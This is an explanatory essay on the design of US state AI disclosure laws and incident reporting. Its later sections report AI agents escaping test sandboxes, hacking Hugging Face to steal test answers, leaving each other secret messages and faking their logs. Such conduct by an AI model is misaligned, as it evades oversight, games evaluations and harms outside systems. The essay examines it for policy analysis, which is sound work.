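# Designing low-penalty disclosure laws that produce usable evidence about AI risk

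## What low-penalty disclosure laws require of AI developers

A low-penalty disclosure law requires companies to publish information about an activity or report it to a public body, with modest fines for failing to do so. It places little or no restriction on the activity itself. Three US states have such laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in 2025 and later amended. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require the biggest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report the most serious incidents to a state agency.

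Governments usually control dangerous activities by means other than disclosure. Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's permission before it acts. Mandatory safety standards specify what a product must do or withstand. Liability leaves the company free to act but makes it pay for the harm it causes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as an alternative to both pre-approval and reliance on liability alone, in which companies disclose how they build, test and monitor their models and the state gains information for later oversight. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, under which a company that sells shares must disclose certain facts but no official decides whether the shares are a good buy. Likewise, the Illinois law gives the state no power to declare a model good or bad.

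Disclosure laws are not sharply distinct from safety standards and licensing. A large developer in California must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. The framework therefore works somewhat like a safety standard, though the company writes it. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement only slightly resembles licensing, because the statement covers such matters as ownership and contact details, and neither statute lists grounds on which the agency could reject a complete one.

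### Why California chose disclosure

The case for this design rests on the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Legislators who act early, on thin evidence, may pass rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm may come first, and a sudden jump in capabilities could leave no time to respond. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the passage and traces how the state moved from a much stricter bill to a light one.

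That heavier bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required independent audits, and created a state board to issue guidance and update the bill's scope. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for a repeat offence, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

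Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but would not accept a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

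Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. The group argued that developers know the most about their own models and should not be left to keep that information to themselves, citing the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. It recommended public disclosure of risks and safeguards. It also proposed mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, because it expected the combination to gather the most evidence.

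SB 53 put part of this into law. It met Newsom's demand for evidence but did little to address the complaint about scope. It kept the computing threshold at 10^26 operations and added a revenue threshold for most duties. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that addressing those risks might require another law.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to meet opponents' concerns cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm, and moved risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. For collecting data, these last changes matter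 at least as much as the lower fine, because they reduce what even a fully compliant company discloses.

Disclosure laws guard fairly well against the danger of bad early rules. If the reports show little danger, companies have lost some staff time, and the state can repeal the law or leave it alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that critics called the law's requirements unduly burdensome, though the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Disclosure does much less to guard against the danger of waiting, because it prevents few harms directly. Its value therefore depends on informative reports reaching people who can write better rules in time.

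There is less time to act now than when the bill passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes risks that were hypothetical then but have since been documented: models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Singer and colleagues still defend the approach as a first step, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management while it builds the means to verify their claims. But a disclosure law only delays action and adds paperwork if it produces nothing anyone can analyse.

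### The four disclosures in SB 53

Nearly everything in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The statute does not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot's bad medical advice, so it will produce no evidence about either.

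A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it handles ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of its own internal use. It must review the framework yearly and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute prescribes the topics but leaves the substance to the company, so a developer can comply whether its thresholds are high or low. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, publishing a vague commitment is safer than publishing a precise one.

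Developers must publish a **transparency report** when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Little of this bears on risk. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in the model card or system card that they already publish with a release. The duty applies only when a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties. Giving it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment.

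**Incident reports.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The category mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office is required to review only the developers' reports.

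Large developers must send the Office confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries partly make up for the fact that transparency reports do not cover a model that a company uses in its own research for months before release. However, the law requires developers to summarise "any assessment" of this risk without specifying how often they must make an assessment or what it must include.

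The first two disclosures are public, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety, and the other two are exempt from California's public records law. Outside researchers will learn about incidents only through the Office's yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting from 1 January 2027. The Office or the Attorney General may share individual incident reports with legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they are not required to.

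### Coverage and the size of the fine

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies are covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. With so few companies, compliance is easy to monitor, but anonymity is hard to preserve because a few details may identify the company that filed a report.

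Developers below the revenue line still have to publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty clauses the same way. A drafter who expects useful reports from young companies with very capable models should treat this as a gap.

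Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to impose it. The penalty applies if a developer fails to provide a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaches its own framework. Every developer liable to the penalty has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is always below 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%.

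Violations of SB 53 can add up, and the law doesn't say how to count them. If a court treated four missed quarterly summaries as four violations, a company at the revenue threshold could owe 0.8% of a year's sales. A penalty of that size is unlikely to change the decision of a company that expects to lose a major customer by reporting. If companies report bad news under SB 53, they will mostly do so for other reasons, such as protecting their reputation or knowing that an employee could go to the Attorney General.

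### New York, Illinois and the European contrast

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and applied to companies that spent over $100 million on computing. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced the computing test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, to a tenth of those amounts. Many summaries from 2025 still give the old figures. An audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'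 *Show Your Work* (2026).

New York's amended law is close to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful and put more weight on the similarities. Illinois then built on the same text. According to the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting are central to all of them. The table follows the California Legislature's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

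| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
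| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years; $1,000 a day if missing | Every year; $1,000 a day if missing |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| First yearly state report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

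As of December 2026, only California's law is in operation. Illinois's law has the most staggered start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties, and 2028 for the frameworks and audits. The statute sets no later date for incident reports, so Illinois may receive these reports for a year before it can compare them with a framework required by its own law. However, companies will already have frameworks on their websites because California's law requires them.

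Unlike the main fine, the daily penalty doesn't require a lawsuit by the Attorney General. In both states the agency can impose it after a hearing. A full year without a disclosure statement would cost $365,000, which is trivial for these companies, but a small penalty that the agency can impose itself is easier to collect than a large one that needs a court case. Both states also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, so the agency need not depend entirely on the general budget. SB 53 has no such charge.

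New York's office, unlike California's, can also make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who and what the law covers, and those changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. People drafting the first version of a reporting scheme don't know which questions will prove useful, so the power to change the questions without a new statute is valuable.

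The largest addition in Illinois is an annual audit, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require one. An independent auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the section on frameworks and disclosures, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. Its maximum fine is still no higher than New York's, which shows that a state can require better evidence while keeping penalties low.

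The EU's AI Act carries heavier penalties. It lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The European law also regulates much more, including many high-risk uses of AI. But Brookings considers California stricter on public disclosure, because developers there must publish their safety frameworks, while European rules let them submit theirs to regulators privately.

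### The federal position

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern about its effect on development. The paper nevertheless finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, reflected in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the enacted laws.

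In October 2026 the White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure from developers. That month the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also published voluntary practices for AI incidents. Companies that follow these practices may produce useful records, but any company can choose not to disclose. California's legislature gave this weakness as its reason for making disclosure mandatory.

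Congress may go further than the states have. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Besides requiring disclosure, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, a form of direct control that the state laws avoid. None would override stronger state laws. Their prospects are doubtful. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress but notes that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

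A federal reporting rule could also reduce what the states learn. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's own incident rules if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. The federal document need not require reports to California, so a developer that chose to follow it could comply fully without sending the state anything. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send the state's agency a copy of each federal report at the same time. Other states would need a similar requirement to keep receiving reports after a federal rule takes effect.

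## Deciding what the reports must let policymakers learn

Before choosing a trigger or writing a form, the drafter of a reporting law should list the decisions that legislators expect to make with the reports. The trigger and the form determine what companies record, and an agency often can't recover details that nobody kept. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page of the California Office of Emergency Services, says that mandatory reporting should give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". A drafter can't decide from such a broad purpose whether to collect near misses, how much technical detail to request or how many days to allow.

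The problem with leaving the purpose vague became clear within a year. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the event. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. A legislator who wanted to know how well developers control their agents could not have relied on SB 53 for a report of the hack.

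### Five uses of reports

Policymakers can use incident reports to send urgent warnings, find new hazards, identify causes, measure trends and check whether safeguards work. There is no agreement on which of these uses AI reports should serve. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The frameworks request quite different technical information, which the paper attributes to a lack of consensus about what the reports are for.

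**Urgent warning.** A warning has to arrive while someone can still limit the harm. It needs to include only which system is involved, what is happening, whether it is continuing and whom to call. The company can explain the cause later. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes SB 53's incident reports mainly as a way to track and address severe events promptly. But the 15-day deadline is slow for a warning, so only the 24-hour notice of imminent danger serves this purpose well.

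An agency looking for new hazards can tolerate gaps and unverified claims, because one odd account can be enough to start an inquiry. It should accept reports from many kinds of people and let them describe events in their own words. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, works this way. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* gives the public de-identified accounts from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, coded by expert analysts. NASA does not verify the accounts, and they are a poor guide to how common a problem is. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* repeats NASA's caution about this for a set of 50 voluntary drone reports.

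Near misses are especially valuable for finding hazards because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a review of incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

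**Causes.** To learn why incidents happen, an agency needs detailed information about a few cases. For an AI agent, this includes logs of its actions, the permissions it had, recent changes to its safeguards and the human decisions that allowed the event. Brief reports rarely contain this much. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that a report may list several drugs and several reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. A report that named an AI model and three software tools connected to it could leave the same ambiguity. SB 53 requires an incident report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. That may be enough for a warning but not to establish a cause.

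Consistency matters more than detail for measuring trends. Companies must count the same events in the same way each year, and analysts must know how much the AI systems were used. The FDA warns against using its drug reports to estimate how often side effects occur, and says that rising totals probably reflect improved reporting. NASA surveyed pilots specifically to track safety incidents, but *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) describes a report that judged the results unfit for measuring rates or trends.

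To judge whether a safeguard works, policymakers need a record of its successes as well as its failures. Suppose a filter lets three dangerous requests through in a year. That is a bad result if users made ten such requests and a good one if they made 10,000. If the law requires reports only of harmful events, policymakers will learn of at most the three failures. Reports must also identify the safeguards in place, so that analysts can see whether models without a particular safeguard are involved in more than their share of incidents.

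One type of report rarely serves all five uses, because their requirements conflict. A 24-hour deadline leaves no time to investigate causes, and a long form discourages people from reporting small oddities. New categories help to capture new hazards but interrupt the consistent data needed to track trends. Fines add another conflict, because people who fear punishment are less willing to report. Wei and Heim find that this is partly why few systems both support learning from incidents and hold companies accountable for them. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

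An AI law that covers fewer than ten large companies hardly needs eight channels. It could require a short first notice of a severe incident, then a fuller account of the causes. Separately, it could collect yearly counts of incidents and of use. Wei and Heim also see a case for phased reports of severe incidents, because complex AI systems take time to investigate. A voluntary channel for near misses would still be useful, because outside testers and users often see things the developer does not.

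### Testing a design on one policy question

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. To decide whether to require developers to isolate agents from outside networks during tests, a legislature would want to know how often agents get out, how strictly developers had isolated them, and whether stricter isolation made escapes rarer.

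Wei and Heim describe the design of a reporting system along seven dimensions. They base these on nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Their scale of risk begins with a hazard, a capability or condition that could cause harm. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation when it is exposed to an environment where it could cause that harm. The table applies the seven dimensions to the isolation question and to SB 53's incident reports.

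| Dimension | Options | Choice for the isolation question | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Tracking severe events, with fines for large developers that fail to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties; usually to a government body | Developers, outside testers and owners of hacked systems; to a body that can read technical logs | Developers and the public; to the Office of Emergency Services |
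| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security | Mostly safety, plus some security breaches involving model weights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for escapes, voluntary for weaker signs | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can follow up | Confidential |
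| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation, then published findings | Optional sharing within government and a yearly summary |

SB 53 falls short mainly because it sets the risk threshold for reporting too high. If an agent enters another company's system and nobody is hurt, the developer will usually have no duty to report it. Such an incident is also hard to classify. Wei and Heim define safety measures as those that protect outsiders from an AI system, and security measures as those that protect the system from outsiders. An escaped agent therefore causes a safety incident for its developer and a security incident for the company it hacks. The two companies might report the same event to different agencies, leaving neither agency with a complete account.

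The framework leaves out some of what the legislature needs. None of its seven dimensions covers exposure (here, the number of test runs), and ten escapes in 50 runs would call for a different response from ten in a million. Wei and Heim also exclude technical methods of detecting incidents and companies' documentation practices. Because they chose well-documented US systems, their review is better evidence of what established systems have in common than of what makes a system succeed. The framework is still useful for avoiding omissions. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, only three discussed all seven dimensions, and 14 did not discuss what should happen after a report arrived.

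### From event to report

An agency will receive a developer's report only if the developer detects the event, the event meets the legal trigger and the developer files. This gives a simple formula:

**expected reports = events × share detected × share meeting the trigger × share filed**

Each share applies to the events left after the previous step. Suppose 100 relevant events occur in a year. Developers detect 60% of them, 20% of the detected events meet the trigger, and developers report half of those. The agency can expect 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6 reports.

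Of the 94 events that never reach the agency, 40 go undetected, 48 fall outside the trigger, and six should have been reported but were not. Better enforcement can recover only those six. Strict underreporting, which counts only reportable events, is 50%, but the agency hears of only 6% of all events.

Epidemiologists use the same structure to estimate how many infections lie behind each reported case. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek healthcare and 55% of those cases reach the notification system, so there are about 3.4 infections for every report. For AI, even the share of incidents detected is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated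 monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A developer that relied on its monitors alone might miss many events or find them late.

The number of reports can double without any change in risk. Suppose 100 events occur, companies detect 60% of them, the law requires reports on 20% of those detected, and companies file half the reports they owe. The agency would then expect six reports. It would expect 12 if companies filed every report they owed, if the state widened the trigger to 40% of detected events, or if people used the models twice as much and each hour of use remained as safe as before. If events doubled to 200 but detection fell to 30%, the agency would still expect six. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that raw counts mix the underlying risk with the amount of use and the tendency to report.

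### What zero reports mean

The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, gives the probability of receiving no reports as e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of reports. When λ is 6, that probability is about 0.25%, so a year with no reports would be strong evidence that there were fewer than 100 events or that one of the assumed shares was too high.

If the trigger catches only 1% of detected events, the expected number of reports falls to 100 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of receiving none in a year with 100 events rises to about 74%. A trigger that requires confirmed harm could be this narrow. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes incidents in which a developer sees the dangerous event, such as a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see any harm that follows outside its own systems.

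How much policymakers can learn from an absence of reports depends on the trigger. Suppose the world has either 100 events a year or, if it is safer, 10. Under the 20% trigger, the probability of no reports is about 0.25% with 100 events and 55% with 10, so that result is about 220 times as likely in the safer world. Under the 1% trigger, the probabilities are 74% and 97%, which makes an absence of reports almost uninformative. Someone who began with even odds would end up only 57% confident of being in the safer world.

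*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, which medical researchers use for zero counts. If none of *n* trial participants suffers a particular side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The same reasoning works for reports, because a Poisson count with a mean of 3 has about a 5% chance of being zero. Dividing 3 by the share of all events that reach the agency gives the largest number of events that is still reasonably compatible with the agency receiving no reports. Under the wider trigger, 6% of events reach the agency, so that number is 3/0.06 = 50. Under the narrower trigger, 0.3% do, so it is 3/0.003 = 1,000.

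All of these figures assume that events and decisions to report them are independent, that every event has the same chance of passing each step, and that the drafter knows the shares. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because so few companies are covered and each is likely to treat its own incidents alike. Basiri and Brunsdon (2022), in *Missing data as data*, describe a similar problem with burglary counts taken from insurers' records. Uninsured homes appear to have no burglaries, however many they suffer. A "zero-inflated" Poisson model allows for this:

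**probability of zero = π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)**

Here π is the chance that something other than an absence of events produces the zero, and λ is the expected count otherwise. Suppose that all 100 events happen at one company, which has a 50% chance of filing every report it owes and a 50% chance of filing none. Under the 20% trigger, λ is 12 if the company files, so the agency still expects six reports overall. But the probability of receiving none rises from 0.25% to about 50%. If the events are spread evenly over five such companies that decide independently, the probability is about 5%.

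Incident counts for driverless cars provide a real example of misleading zeros. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these cars. The database listed no incidents in 54% of the months they compared, although companies reported at least one collision in every month.

### Four tests of usable evidence

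Checking that a reporting system exists is easier than checking that its data are useful. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of specific incidents. A government could meet all of these and still be unable to answer the isolation question. The evidence must pass four further tests.

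**Coverage** is the share of relevant events that reach the agency. The agency can measure trends even if this share is low, as long as it is stable and the agency can estimate it. If the share is unknown, the agency can't tell whether a rise in reports means more events, or whether a year without reports means there were none. An agency looking for new hazards can accept much patchier coverage, provided that unusual cases reach it.

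**Comparability** means that two companies would report the same event in the same way, and would do so again next year. Sidhu and colleagues list a basic open question, which is whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If one developer files a single report on 1,000 failures and another files 1,000 reports, policymakers can't tell from the totals which developer is safer.

A report has **causal detail** if a competent reader can work out from it why the event happened and which safeguards failed or held. An agency doesn't need this for every incident. It will learn more about causes from full records of a few well-chosen cases than from hundreds of one-paragraph descriptions.

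**Access** means that people able to analyse the reports can obtain them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government body that receives reports needs secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and authority to respond. It also proposes sharing information on risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts. NASA lets anyone download its aviation reports, up to 10,000 records at a time. California guarantees outside researchers only the yearly summary. Publishing full reports could help an attacker, but the state could let vetted researchers study them under confidentiality rules.

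## Choosing which events must be reported

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", a term all three states define with the same four categories. The categories have no names in the statutes, so the names in this table are shorthand.

| Category | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Someone gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, altered them or took them | Death or bodily injury |
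| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the model's conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

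The harm requirements produce some odd results. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to tell the state unless the theft led to a death or injury, and by then the developer might be unable to connect the two. California's whistleblower provisions define weight theft more broadly, to include theft that leads to property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

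The category of catastrophic harm uses the same thresholds as the definition of catastrophic risk, and a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A cyberattack by an AI agent that cost its victims $300 million in repairs and $5 billion in market value would therefore fall below the property damage threshold.

Loss of control needs to cause only one injury to be reportable, but none of the three statutes defines it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal legislation, Khan (2026) notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating it. If an agent kept running for ten minutes after being told to stop and then complied, a developer and an agency could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had lost control.

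Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone is hurt. The first major test of the definition therefore turned on it.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one already public and one unreleased, could hack. Researchers had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the models to an isolated environment. Without being told to, the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

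The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the breach met the shared definition. They ruled out the categories that require harm because, although OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category was deception, which has three elements.

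**Deceiving the developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena also saw a more innocent explanation, that the models were simply using every available means to solve the task. In July the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

Later evidence supports the case for deception. According to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, an outside investigation published in late August found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than escaping from a test environment, but the finding came out about six weeks after the breach. Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition is that developers must know such facts before they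 report, even though incident reports are supposed to produce them.

The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, so the wording supports Arnold and Llerena's view that the breach is not excluded. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the breach as excluded because it began during an evaluation.

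The exclusion for testing is sensible when researchers deliberately tempt a model to deceive them, because otherwise every test in which the model did so would be a reportable incident. But if the exclusion covered everything that happened during any test, the law would miss many of the events that matter most, because developers often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The breach did little financial damage and fell far short of the mass injury or destruction that the statutes describe. It showed that the models had dangerous abilities, but most improvements in AI models also increase the harm an agent could do.

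However, the definition of catastrophic risk lists several kinds of conduct, and the models engaged in at least two of them: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of their developer's control. Their conduct fell short of the definition only in the scale of the harm. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a small event of this type demonstrates a greater risk of a large one.

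Because an event must meet every element, moderate doubts about each add up to serious doubt about whether it is reportable. Suppose a company's lawyers think there is a 70% chance that an event meets the deception element, an 80% chance that it falls outside the evaluation exclusion and a 30% chance that it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. If these chances are independent, the chance that the event is reportable is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 17%. If either deception or increased risk were enough by itself, the chance would be 1 − (0.3 × 0.7), or 79%. Arnold and Llerena recommend a change of this kind, making deception or loss of control sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report.

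New York and Illinois reduce the uncertainty slightly, because a developer's reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting deadline. But that belief must still cover every element of the definition of an incident.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This view doesn't bind a court, and the state's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the breach, but a developer with a similar incident can now reasonably assume that it need not report it. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not trigger the law either.

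### The same breach under the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted a reporting mandate early. Wei and Heim found that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had one for general-purpose AI. Under the AI Act, a malfunction or other event involving an AI system is a **serious incident** if it causes one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
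- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is also a harm threshold, but it is much lower than California's in most respects. The definition has no dollar figure, covers harm caused indirectly and doesn't require deception. It is also vaguer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of the terms loosely or not at all, so a company must judge for itself how much harm to property is "serious".

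Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission has published a template for these reports, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. The Commission has also drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but the law firm Freshfields points out that the guidance covers a separate duty for high-risk systems, not Article 55.

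*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

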